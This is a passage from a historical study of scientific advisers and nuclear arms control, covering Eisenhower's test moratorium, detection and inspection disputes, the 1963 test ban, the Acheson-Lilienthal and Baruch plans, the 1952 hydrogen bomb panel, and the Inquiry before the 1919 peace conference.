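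The problem Krasner raises, that leaders give access to people who already agree with them, is smaller here than in most cases. Eisenhower brought the scientists in because a satellite had frightened the public, and the meeting of 15 October was about the state of American science. He does not seem to have chosen them for their views on nuclear testing, so his later actions on testing are better evidence of their influence than they would be if he had.

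### From a panel in January to a moratorium in October

On 6 January 1958 the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that the United States was losing support at the United Nations because of fallout. Killian, whom Eisenhower had invited to the meeting, offered to have scientists study a ban. The physicist Hans Bethe chaired the resulting panel, which had to assess how a ban would affect American and Soviet weapons and how well anyone could detect cheating.

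Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, list eleven panel members, all of whom worked on nuclear weapons or on detecting tests. Several were military officers, and one, Herbert York, directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore that Teller had helped establish. Bethe thought most members were sceptical of a ban at first, but they came to believe that continued testing would help the Soviet Union catch up. Bethe himself had opposed developing the hydrogen bomb in 1950 and probably favoured a ban from the start, but the panel's membership made it hard to dismiss as a group of his friends.

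The panel reported in late March that the United States should be ahead in nearly all weight classes of nuclear weapon by the end of the year. It thought that monitoring stations, on-site inspections and flights over Soviet territory could police a ban, but acknowledged that underground tests would be hard to detect. Jacobson and Stein write that the panel also thought stopping tests soon was in the country's interest. The President's Science Advisory Committee (1959) recorded in a secret list of its actions that the report went to the Council "without recommendations".

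The committee met at an Air Force base in Puerto Rico from 8 to 10 April and concluded that an agreement to stop testing would preserve a lead that the United States could not otherwise keep. It recommended that the country seek an agreement as soon as possible after finishing the tests it had planned for that year. Killian recalled that this was the only time the committee voted, and that only York voted against.

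Killian said the Puerto Rico meeting was meant to decide whether the members could support Eisenhower's plans for talks with the Soviets, which suggests he thought the president already wanted a ban. But Killian's memory of the order of events is unreliable. In the interview he said he told the National Security Council about the Puerto Rico conclusions at a meeting where Dulles complained about fallout, and that Eisenhower then wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Dulles made that complaint in January, three months before the Puerto Rico trip, so Killian probably combined two meetings.

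On 31 March the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of tests, announced that it would stop testing. Dulles had expected this. A few days earlier, knowing what Bethe's panel was about to report, he had argued that the United States should stop first, mainly because of world opinion. Strauss and the Pentagon objected, and even Bethe wanted to complete the planned American tests. Eisenhower dismissed the Soviet announcement as a "gimmick". On 8 April, the day the committee began its meeting in Puerto Rico, he sent Khrushchev a letter drafted by Dulles, proposing that technical experts meet to discuss ways of controlling armaments. Dulles thought Khrushchev was very unlikely to agree.

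The committee's report went to a cabinet committee on 17 April. Eisenhower wrote to Khrushchev again on 28 April, this time linking the technical talks specifically to a suspension of tests, which Washington had until then treated as one part of a larger disarmament agreement. The timing suggests the scientists contributed to this change. But the State Department, which drafted the letter, was anxious to answer Soviet propaganda and did not consult the Pentagon or the Atomic Energy Commission. Khrushchev accepted on 9 May, to the surprise of most American officials.

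The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July, with specialists from four Western and four Communist countries. James Fisk, a member of the science advisory committee, led the Americans. The experts studied four ways of detecting an explosion: collecting radioactive debris from the air, listening for sound waves, recording tremors in the ground and picking up radio signals. On 21 August they agreed on a report proposing about 170 control posts. According to Burr and Montford, the experts thought this network could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the energy of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The experts did not settle who would staff the posts or how the control organization would decide to send inspectors.

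The next day Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Strauss, who had recently left the Atomic Energy Commission, had come to see him on 20 August to argue against it. According to Strauss's record, Eisenhower answered that the commission's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future". All three countries carried out more tests in September and October, and diplomats in Geneva began negotiating a permanent ban on 31 October. The moratorium that followed lasted nearly three years.

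### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

An underground explosion squeezes the surrounding rock and sends out waves that instruments can record thousands of miles away. Detecting an event means picking out these waves from the constant slight shaking caused by wind, surf and traffic. Identifying it, which is harder, means working out whether it was a bomb or an earthquake.

The Geneva experts relied mainly on the direction of the ground's first movement to distinguish bombs from earthquakes. A bomb pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the first movement at every station should be a push away from the source. In most earthquakes, two blocks of rock slip past each other, so some stations record a push first and others a pull. A clear pull at even one station is therefore a sign of an earthquake. If the event is small, the first movement may be too faint to distinguish from the background, and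 the stronger waves that follow are much harder to identify as coming from a bomb or an earthquake.

Small earthquakes are also far more common than large ones, with roughly ten times as many for each one-unit drop in magnitude. Negotiators who wanted to detect smaller bombs therefore had to deal with many more earthquakes that could be mistaken for bombs.

Depth can help distinguish earthquakes from explosions, because many earthquakes begin deeper than anyone can drill to set off a bomb. But the Gnome test in December 1961 showed how uncertain depth estimates could be. American engineers exploded a five-kiloton device 1,200 feet down in a bed of salt in New Mexico. Jacobson and Stein write that American scientists, using the seismic waves alone, put the depth at 80 miles and would have concluded that it was an earthquake. The scientists' estimate of the location was also so far off that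 inspectors would have had no right to search the real site under the American proposals of the time.

### New findings against the ban

Just before the moratorium, the United States held the Hardtack II tests, some of them underground. The Air Force office that monitored foreign tests analysed the tremors and concluded that bombs were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. It also estimated that the Soviet Union had many more small earthquakes of the relevant size. On Killian's recommendation, the Pentagon had a group of senior seismologists check the data, and the science advisory committee announced the result on 5 January 1959.

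The Soviet delegation refused to discuss the new data and insisted that the Geneva report was the only technical basis for a treaty. Dulles told Eisenhower that the Soviets would regard the reversal as a breach of faith. Less than a year after helping persuade the president that a ban was possible, the committee had weakened his negotiators' case for one.

The estimate of Soviet earthquakes was much too high. Soviet scientists said so at the time, and some Air Force scientists had doubts, but so few people were cleared to see the work that nobody found the error for several years. Neither Bethe's panel nor the science advisory committee had a seismologist among its members in 1958. A panel with one might have been more cautious about the Geneva system at first and more sceptical of the Air Force figures later.

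Opponents of a ban also had a theory about how a country could cheat. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, calculated that a bomb exploded in a very large underground cavity would produce much weaker tremors. The hot gas expands before it reaches the cavity's walls, so it pushes on them more gently than in a tight hole, where the blast crushes the surrounding rock. Less of the energy then goes into seismic waves. Bethe had assumed that the size of the hole made no difference, but he checked the theory and admitted that Latter was right. Haas would expect such an admission from a member of an epistemic community, even though it helped the ban's opponents.

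Robert Bacher, another member of the committee, told senior officials in July 1959 that a ten-kiloton test would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres. A sphere of that volume is about 124 metres across. He put the cost at $2–4 million and doubted that the idea was practical, though he said the theory had survived severe scrutiny. That estimate now looks optimistic. Jacobson and Stein report that the United States later budgeted $3.2 million and almost a year's work for an experimental cavity to hold a 100-ton explosion, one-hundredth the size of the test Bacher had discussed. By September 1965 the United States had still not fired a nuclear device in such a cavity.

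On 23 July 1959 George Kistiakowsky, who had just replaced Killian as science adviser, briefed Eisenhower. Using the mistaken earthquake figures, he said that about 1,715 events a year in the Soviet Union would look like explosions of half a kiloton or more. Inspectors would have almost no chance of catching even one of a series of tests below five kilotons unless they visited every event. He added that exploding a 100-kiloton bomb in a large cavity might reduce its signal by a factor of 200, to that of a half-kiloton bomb. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests". In the following months he moved towards a limited agreement with a joint programme of research on detection.

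Eisenhower wanted a ban and had told Kistiakowsky it was a priority, yet he accepted advice that made one harder to obtain. This is the clearest evidence that scientists influenced what he believed, rather than simply giving him reasons to do what he wanted.

### The number of inspections

If instruments could not identify every tremor, inspectors would have to visit some of the suspicious sites to look for signs of a test. In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested agreeing on a fixed number of visits a year, so that the control organization would not have to vote on each one. Documents collected by Burr and Montford show that the two sides then argued about the number.

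| Date | American position, inspections a year | Soviet position, inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1959 | Officials discussed 100 | "No large number" |
| Mid-1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | Between 12 and 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | Between 12 and 20 | None |
| Early 1963 | Between 8 and 10, with private authority to accept 5 | 2 or 3 |

The figure of 20 inspections came from a plan to inspect one-fifth of the unidentified events above a certain size, which implies about 100 such events a year. If inspectors chose sites at random and always found evidence where there had been a test, a country that held one secret test would have a 20 per cent chance of being caught, and a country that held five would have a 67 per cent chance. With three inspections instead of 20, the chance of catching at least one of the five tests would fall to 14 per cent. In practice inspectors would have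 used intelligence to choose the most suspicious sites, but they might have found nothing even at the site of a test. Harold Brown, a physicist who advised the American delegation, thought the inspectors' chance of success was very small.

The right number therefore depended on how much risk of detection would deter Moscow, a question outside seismologists' expertise. In March 1959 the acting Secretary of State, Christian Herter, reported that Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence". John McCone, Strauss's successor at the Atomic Energy Commission, found this worrying and called it a new concept. Conservative Senate Republicans wanted a system that would catch every violation.

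The two sides nearly reached agreement in spring 1960. In February the United States had proposed to ban all tests except underground ones too small to identify reliably, which then meant those below about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted on condition that everyone also suspended the small tests while scientists worked on detection. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed this, but Eisenhower agreed to a one-year suspension after the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, pressed for one. The leaders planned to settle the length of the suspension and the number of inspections at a summit in Paris in May.

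On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of an agreement in Paris disappeared. Killian's 1954 study of surprise attack had recommended developing the U-2, so advice the government had taken from one group of scientific advisers contributed to the failure of a policy that many of them supported.

Macmillan blamed the scientists' theories for the lost opportunity, later telling John Kennedy that it was "all the fault of the American 'big hole' obsession" and the large number of inspections it led Washington to demand. His explanation is too simple, since the Soviet Union had not agreed to any number by May 1960 and offered only three in July.

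### Did Eisenhower already want a ban?

The documents support much of Greene's thesis. Eisenhower showed interest in a moratorium in 1954, questioned the need for more bombs in 1955 and rejected Strauss's arguments in 1958. In 1960 he overruled the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, saying he "could not stand out against some kind of reasonable solution". By then he knew how uncertain the detection of underground tests was, so he was not simply following the scientists' latest advice.

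Greene's evidence is less convincing on how much Eisenhower wanted a ban before 1958. Eisenhower's recorded remarks from 1954 are about embarrassing the Soviets, and in January 1959 he and his advisers were still discussing the "propaganda mileage" of the moratorium. He was reluctant to oppose Strauss for several years, although no one could have forced him to keep Strauss as an adviser or to consult only Strauss's friends. A leader who strongly wanted a ban might have asked for another opinion sooner.

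The best explanation is that Eisenhower already wanted a ban but doubted that it would be safe, and the new advisers persuaded him that it would be. Strauss, Teller and Lawrence had told him that stopping tests would endanger the country. Bethe's panel and the science advisory committee told him that it would preserve an American lead and that monitors could catch most cheating. Without the new advisers, he would have had only Dulles's argument about world opinion to weigh against his nuclear experts' objections, and that argument had not been enough in March 1958. The new advisers therefore probably influenced at least the timing of the moratorium, though Soviet pressure and fallout might have forced him to stop testing later anyway.

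### Kennedy's science advisers and the end of the moratorium

Kennedy wanted a ban mainly to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. In summer 1961 he asked a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky whether the United States needed to resume testing. The panel saw no urgent technical need and said political and military considerations should decide the matter. The Joint Chiefs of Staff strongly criticized its report. Before Kennedy had to choose, the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September, during the Berlin crisis. He ordered underground tests within days.

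Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, failed to dissuade him from resuming tests in the atmosphere, although the two were close and Kennedy shared his doubts about the military value of more tests. According to Jacobson and Stein, William Foster, the head of the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, persuaded Kennedy to test. Foster warned that if the Soviet Union held a second series of tests and the United States had held none, Moscow might gain an important advantage and the Senate would be unlikely to approve a treaty. Kennedy announced the tests in March 1962.

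Wiesner had more success with the draft treaty. He and the chief negotiator, Arthur Dean, had long wanted to drop the exemption for small underground tests, because they expected the two sides to argue endlessly over whether a given tremor was above the limit. Kennedy agreed, but the Soviet Union rejected the new draft immediately.

By mid-1962 Vela, a research programme set up to improve test detection, had found that the Soviet Union had fewer small earthquakes than American officials had believed. A given number of inspections would therefore cover a larger share of them, so Washington reduced its demand to between eight and ten inspections. Soviet diplomats said the data proved that no inspections were necessary. In August the United States and Britain offered two draft treaties, one banning all tests and the other banning all except underground tests, but Khrushchev rejected both.

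### Fallout, Cuba and Khrushchev

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both governments more interested in an agreement, but it did not resolve the dispute over inspections. In December Khrushchev accepted two or three inspections a year, apparently believing that Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that number would be enough. Dean denied saying so. In early 1963 Foster had permission to settle for five, but the Soviet negotiators would not go above three. When the British ambassador told Khrushchev that Western scientists considered inspections essential, he replied that those scientists worked for governments that wanted to send spies into his country.

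Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was relatively weak. He had some reason to be suspicious, since Eisenhower had privately valued inspection as a way to get "qualified observers" into Soviet territory. Better seismographs could reduce the number of inspections the Americans needed, but Khrushchev would still have been unwilling to admit foreigners, so the scientific case for inspections was largely irrelevant to him.

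On 2 July 1963, three weeks after Kennedy had called for better relations in a speech at American University, Khrushchev proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, reached Moscow in mid-July, and negotiators agreed on the text within days. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it on 5 August.

The United States had proposed much the same limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, so the change that made a treaty possible came from Moscow. Harriman thought that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, which was about to test its own bomb and had quarrelled bitterly with the Soviet Union. The CIA also suggested that he hoped to reduce military spending. Neither motive depended on anything American scientists had told their president.

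Protests against fallout explain what the treaty covered better than the advisers' work does. The treaty banned the tests that spread most of the radioactive dust but let governments go on developing weapons underground. Dulles had cited world opinion in 1958, and Khrushchev said in 1963 that the limited ban satisfied it. Scientists outside government had helped create that opinion by publicizing the danger of fallout, while the president's advisers worked mainly on detection and military advantage.

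Judging advisers' influence by how closely the treaty matched their advice would wrongly credit McCone. The science advisory committee had wanted a complete halt to testing. McCone, who opposed the moratorium, had proposed in January 1959 to ban atmospheric tests and allow underground ones until someone solved the problem of detecting them. The treaty was much closer to his plan, but his advice did not cause it. Kennedy's negotiators accepted a limited ban only because they could not get a complete one.

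### Where the advice worked and where it failed

Of the five steps from advice to settlement, the scientists succeeded most at reaching the president. Before Sputnik, Strauss usually kept those who favoured a ban from reaching Eisenhower. Afterwards, Killian and Kistiakowsky could see the president when they needed to, and the policy changed shortly after they gained this access.

Eisenhower's position also changed, in both directions. In 1958 the scientists gave him confidence that monitors could detect violations of a complete ban, but in 1959 their advice removed much of that confidence. They had less need to persuade Kennedy because he already favoured a ban, and they failed to change his mind about atmospheric tests.

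The government followed only part of the advice. Eisenhower stopped the tests and opened negotiations, but the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission kept pressing him to resume testing. The disagreement continued under Kennedy. In June 1963 his officials were reluctant to publish their latest draft of a complete ban because they feared the Joint Chiefs would criticize it before Congress.

The plan for a complete ban failed when it needed the other parties' agreement. Experts from both sides had agreed on a monitoring system in 1958, but their governments never agreed on who would run it or how many inspectors could visit. By the time American scientists corrected the earthquake estimates, Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer of inspections. He later renewed it, but for only two or three a year.

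The Senate approved the limited treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September 1963. The Joint Chiefs had supported it on four conditions: an aggressive programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing, and better monitoring of other countries. Kennedy accepted these conditions because the treaty would probably have failed if the Chiefs had testified against it. His promise to continue underground tests conflicted with the science advisory committee's hope in 1958 of slowing the development of new weapons by ending all tests.

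## Why expert plans for control of atomic energy failed, 1944-1952

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had unusually good access to political leaders for an adviser. He escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and became a consultant to the Allied atomic bomb project. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August. He warned both of a postwar arms race and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the project so that talks on international control could begin, but neither leader did.

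Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) report that Bohr came away from meeting Roosevelt thinking he had made an impression, but Roosevelt was known for not disagreeing with people to their faces. In September 1944, he and Churchill privately rejected Bohr's idea and agreed to have his activities investigated in case he leaked secrets. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

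Bohr advised both Roosevelt and Churchill but changed neither's position, so access alone was not enough. His proposal was also vague. He called for a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but did not explain how anyone would check compliance or what would happen to existing bombs. A more detailed plan would probably not have helped in 1944, because Churchill objected to telling the Russians anything at all. Two years later, a panel produced a detailed plan.

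### Seven weeks of lessons in physics

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission, and the United States needed a proposal to present to it. Dean Acheson's committee at the State Department appointed a five-member board of consultants on 23 January. The board's chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, taught the others the physics and wrote much of the report.

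Zaidi and Dafoe's claim that the other members knew very little about atomic energy is unfair to Charles Thomas of the Monsanto chemical company, who had been the bomb project's general chemical adviser, according to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). But Lilienthal and the telephone executive Chester Barnard had a great deal to learn. The members toured the plants at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, questioned scientists and geologists, and from late February met almost every day.

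The panel's members at first expected only to list options with the strengths and weaknesses of each. They started far apart, but after about a month they agreed on a single plan. In their report, they attributed their agreement to close study of the facts and thought other people could reach the same view that way. This is the kind of learning that Haas describes, but few of the people who had to approve the plan could spend seven weeks on it. President Harry Truman absorbed only short briefings.

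### Why the board preferred ownership to inspection

Earlier American plans had relied on sharing scientific information and sending inspectors to check that nobody was making bombs. The board also began with inspection, but concluded that inspection alone could not work. A reactor that produces electricity can also produce plutonium for bombs, so an inspector would have to judge what the operators intended. The board cited an estimate that one plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters.

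The board also doubted that good scientists would want to be inspectors. Inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind the people they were watching, and could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they didn't know. A large force of foreigners asking questions in mines and laboratories would cause resentment, in the United States as much as anywhere.

The board therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and reactors that made plutonium. Only the authority could conduct research into atomic explosives. National governments and private firms could use radioactive materials in medicine and research, and operate certain reactors under licence.

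Detection would be simpler if only the authority could own and work uranium mines, because any other mine would be a violation as soon as it opened. If governments could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to follow the ore to find out how they used it. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized them, no single country would have them all.

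The board influenced the American proposal. In December 1945 the State Department's official plan still relied on exchanging information and then introducing inspection in stages. By June 1946 the United States was proposing the board's idea of an international authority that would own the most dangerous plants.

### Denaturing and the supply of uranium

The plan allowed countries to run power reactors because the board thought it could make their fuel unsuitable for bombs. The method, called denaturing, was to mix the explosive material with another isotope of the same element, which has a different atomic weight. Isotopes of an element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a country could not remove the added one by ordinary chemistry. It would need a plant like those at Oak Ridge, though smaller, to separate the isotopes.

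The board acknowledged that a country could build a separation plant. It estimated that making a few bombs from the fuel of one power reactor might take two or three years, which would give other countries time to respond. But after the report came out on 28 March, many readers thought denaturing made the fuel safe. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the bomb project, convened a group of its scientists, and on 9 April the State Department released a statement by twelve of them, including Oppenheimer and Thomas. They said that building a separation plant and processing enough material would probably take one to three years, but that a country that already had a plant might need only months.

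They added that some denatured materials could still make a weaker bomb. This turned out to be a serious problem with plutonium. Its denaturant would be the isotope plutonium-240, which constantly emits neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. But even a greatly weakened atomic bomb is very destructive, and in 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made with plutonium it classed as reactor-grade.

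Zaidi and Dafoe's claim that denaturing is not technically possible is too strong for uranium. Engineers still dilute bomb-grade uranium with uranium-238 to make reactor fuel, and anyone who wants to use that fuel in a bomb has to enrich it again. Because denaturing does not work for plutonium, the authority would have had to run or closely guard many more power reactors, but it would still have owned the mines and the most dangerous plants.

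The board's more important assumption was that rich uranium deposits occurred only in a few kinds of geological formation, so the authority could find and control them. According to Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, prospectors had found so much more uranium by the 1950s that controlling the mines was no longer workable. An authority founded in 1946 would have had to rely more and more on inspection, which the board had judged inadequate.

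### Baruch takes over

On 17 March 1946, the day Acheson's committee sent the report to Secretary of State James Byrnes, Truman asked Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the UN commission. Baruch was a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents since the First World War. Truman chose him largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and gave him authority to make policy as well as present it. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the board's report and picked his advisers from friends and associates who knew little about atomic matters.

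He presented his version on 14 June. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a different plan.

| Issue | Board of consultants | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines and refineries | The authority owns or leases deposits and runs the mines and refineries | Private firms could run them, under licence or inspection | No international ownership |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up at a late stage, with no date set | The United States gives them up after controls are working | Their owners destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
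| Punishment for violations | Left open | "Immediate, swift, and sure", possibly including atomic attack | Each country punishes violations under its own laws |
| Veto in the Security Council | Left open | No veto over punishment | The veto stays |

Historians disagree about how much Baruch changed the plan. The Department of Energy calls enforcement his one major change, while Zaidi and Dafoe also stress that he returned mining to private industry and made a survey of Soviet uranium the first step. The survey probably worried Moscow more, because the United States would have learned where Soviet uranium was before giving up anything comparable, and could then have abandoned the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had two cards and Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

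The quarrel over the veto had less practical importance. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, whatever the Security Council's rules. Acheson made this objection, but Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto in such cases was essential, so he could not easily back down.

The scientists disliked Baruch's appointment but could not reverse it. The board had finished its work, and none of its members had regular access to Truman. Oppenheimer had met Truman in October 1945 and spoken of having blood on his own hands, after which Truman called him a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him at a distance. Baruch asked Oppenheimer to be his scientific adviser, but Oppenheimer declined. Many other scientists were busy with a domestic dispute over whether soldiers or civilians should control American atomic energy.

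### How Groves's estimate prevailed

Baruch saw little reason to compromise. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams, 2005) quotes him as saying that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it", because it had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not. The strength of that position depended on how long the American monopoly would last.

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. From November 1945 Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about a year later than Bush and Conant's warning implied and sixteen years earlier than Groves expected. Accepting international control meant giving up a generation of American supremacy by Groves's estimate, but only a few years of it by Bush and Conant's.

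Groves prevailed partly because he controlled access to information. He had divided the project into compartments during the war, and secrecy rules kept Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard from arguing against him openly. He based his prediction of a long monopoly largely on a programme to buy up uranium, which he claimed in December 1945 controlled 97 per cent of world output. He thought the Soviet Union had only poor ore and could not exploit it quickly. Few people could question his reasoning because the buying programme was a state secret, and most listeners assumed that his access to secret information made his forecast the best. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute Truman's belief in a long monopoly directly to Groves.

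The board, which had access to the same installations, wrote that claims of a lasting monopoly had met "great and widespread skepticism". A better estimate was therefore available in Washington, but Groves could reach Truman directly and the board could not. This supports the view that access to leaders matters, though here it helped an expert who was wrong. Groves also wrongly thought the United States could buy up nearly all the good uranium ore, and the board made a related mistake in thinking an international authority could own it.

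Secrecy also hid how few bombs the United States had. A military plan of January 1946 called for 196 bombs, but the country had about seven at the end of that year. Truman himself was shocked when he learned the size of the stockpile in 1947.

A correct estimate might have made Truman's officials more willing to bargain, but it probably would not have persuaded them to give up the bomb. They were sending soldiers home from Europe and relied on atomic weapons to deter the much larger Soviet army. Even a four-year monopoly would have been useful for that.

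### Could the original plan have succeeded?

Summerscales writes that Soviet leaders were cautiously interested in the board's report and immediately rejected Baruch's plan, but gives no evidence of that interest. The documents from Stalin's files suggest otherwise. The historian David Holloway, who describes them in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, notes that Stalin began a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

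In October 1946 the Soviet diplomat Arkady Sobolev told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". That objection applied at least as strongly to the board's plan, which would have had foreigners own and run Soviet mines rather than inspect them, as Baruch proposed. The letter sending the board's report to Byrnes also put raw materials first in the transfer of control and let Washington decide when to stop making bombs. Without Baruch's punishments the plan would have sounded less threatening, but the Soviet Union would still have had to reveal its uranium while the Americans kept their weapons.

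The Soviet side had expert advice too. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, wrote to the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. About two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and Holloway suspects that the letter and the remark were connected. In November Stalin approved Molotov's proposal for special inspection bodies under the Security Council. Molotov had given him another reason to act, which was that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting control. Skobeltsyn may well have influenced what his government said, but Stalin was still building his bomb and had a veto over anything the inspection bodies did.

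On 31 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Moscow could veto the plan in the Security Council, so it went no further.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. They think a deal would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or rough military equality between the United States and the Soviet Union. They also describe a problem with inspection that better drafting could not remove, because inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed so much about Soviet forces and industry that Moscow would have considered it a danger.

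### Whether political skill would have helped

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that technical experts can have significant power over policy, and that their influence depends on their political sophistication. George Kennan, a State Department expert on the Soviet Union, met atomic scientists in 1946 and described them as politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". The scientists were unprepared for Baruch's appointment and for the spy scandal of February 1946, which turned public opinion towards secrecy and military control.

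These two conclusions are compatible if they apply to different steps. Political skill could have changed the American proposal. If Oppenheimer had made a better impression on Truman, or accepted Baruch's offer, he might have kept the mines under the authority and persuaded Baruch to drop the quarrel over the veto. The board did well when it had skilled political allies. Acheson brought it the support of much of the State Department, and even Groves, who had tried to replace the board with his own technical advisers, signed the letter recommending its report.

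There is little reason to think that more skilful experts would have secured a treaty. Baruch had Truman's authority and the confidence of Congress, and he failed as well. A more tactful American plan would still have required Stalin to admit foreigners and stop his bomb programme, and no scientist in Washington could make him willing to do so. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation for the failure, though he also blamed the United States for relying on UN forums instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly.

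### The panel that wanted to delay the hydrogen bomb

By 1952 the United States and the Soviet Union both had atomic bombs, and the United States was preparing to test a far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Acheson, now Secretary of State, appointed the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament that April. The panel had more political experience than most groups of scientists. Oppenheimer chaired it, and Bush served with Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the CIA, and the heads of Dartmouth College and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. McGeorge Bundy, later Kennedy's national security adviser, was its secretary.

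The first full test of a hydrogen bomb, code-named Mike, was due on 1 November, three days before the presidential election. The panel proposed postponing it and exploring an agreement with Moscow that neither side would test such a weapon. The agreement would not have needed inspectors inside either country, the main obstacle in 1946, because instruments elsewhere could detect an explosion that large. A country could go on designing hydrogen bombs in secret, but could not be confident that one worked without testing it. The panel also thought that the next president should make such an important decision, and that Soviet scientists might learn something from the test's debris.

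Bush took the case for postponing the Mike test to Acheson in person. In October senior officials rejected the idea, and Robert Lovett, the defense secretary, wanted any papers on it destroyed. Truman would have preferred to wait until after the election but did not order a delay. Mike exploded on schedule with a force of about ten megatons, nearly 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The panel had politically experienced members, access to the Secretary of State and a proposal that needed no foreign inspectors, yet it failed to persuade the American government. The armed services wanted the hydrogen bomb, and officials feared that the Soviet Union would use any delay to catch up. Truman had ordered work on the bomb in 1950 against the advice of a committee that Oppenheimer also chaired, so he had already heard and rejected a stronger version of the panel's argument.

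Nobody put the proposal to Moscow, so its chances there are uncertain, but they were probably poor. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint on the weapon as a trick or a sign of weakness, and exploited it. Stalin died in March 1953, but his successors tested a smaller thermonuclear device that August. Bush nevertheless testified in 1954 that he believed the Mike test had ended the only kind of agreement then possible with the Soviet Union.

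The panel's final report had more influence. In January 1953 it advised the government to tell the American public more about the arms race, share more with allies, improve defences against air attack, give less attention to disarmament talks at the UN and communicate better with Soviet leaders. Dwight Eisenhower, who took office that month, was interested in the first recommendation. His staff began a speech about the nuclear danger under the name Operation Candor, and after many drafts it became the "Atoms for Peace" address of December 1953. Eisenhower described the danger in general terms but gave no figures for the American stockpile. The speech's main proposal, an international agency to share nuclear materials for peaceful use, had not come from the panel.

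## What experts could and could not settle at the peace of 1919

The atomic plans of 1946 and 1952 failed partly because leaders had already committed themselves to a weapon, but two cases are too few to tell how much that commitment mattered. The Paris Peace Conference of 1919 allows a better comparison because Woodrow Wilson brought one group of experts to Paris and consulted them on dozens of disputes. In some disputes a leader had made a public promise or signed a treaty, and in others no leader cared much about the outcome. The president and his experts were the same throughout, so differences in the results probably came from the disputes themselves.

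### How the Inquiry's work reached Wilson

The State Department expected to run the preparations for peace itself. In August 1917 Breckinridge Long, an assistant secretary, proposed a secret bureau of specialists under the Secretary of State, Robert Lansing. A department memorandum the next month suggested commissioning papers of up to 15,000 words on each likely subject. Both documents are in the official papers published as *The Paris Peace Conference, 1919*. Wilson instead gave the work to Edward House, a friend who held no office. The resulting organization, the Inquiry, formally belonged to the State Department, but Glant notes that Lansing had no say in it. Congress had no say either, because Wilson paid for it from a war fund.

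So no rival office could block the route through House to the president. The experts spent about $240,000 and assembled some 2,000 reports and almost 1,500 maps, but they wrote only a quarter of the reports themselves. Some of the experts were new to their subjects. Charles Seymour, a 32-year-old Yale historian who headed the work on Austria-Hungary, had to learn about the empire from scratch. In May 1918 Walter Lippmann, the group's secretary, complained of a shortage of first-rate men for Russia, the Balkans, Turkey and Africa, according to the Office of the Historian's *List of Papers*.

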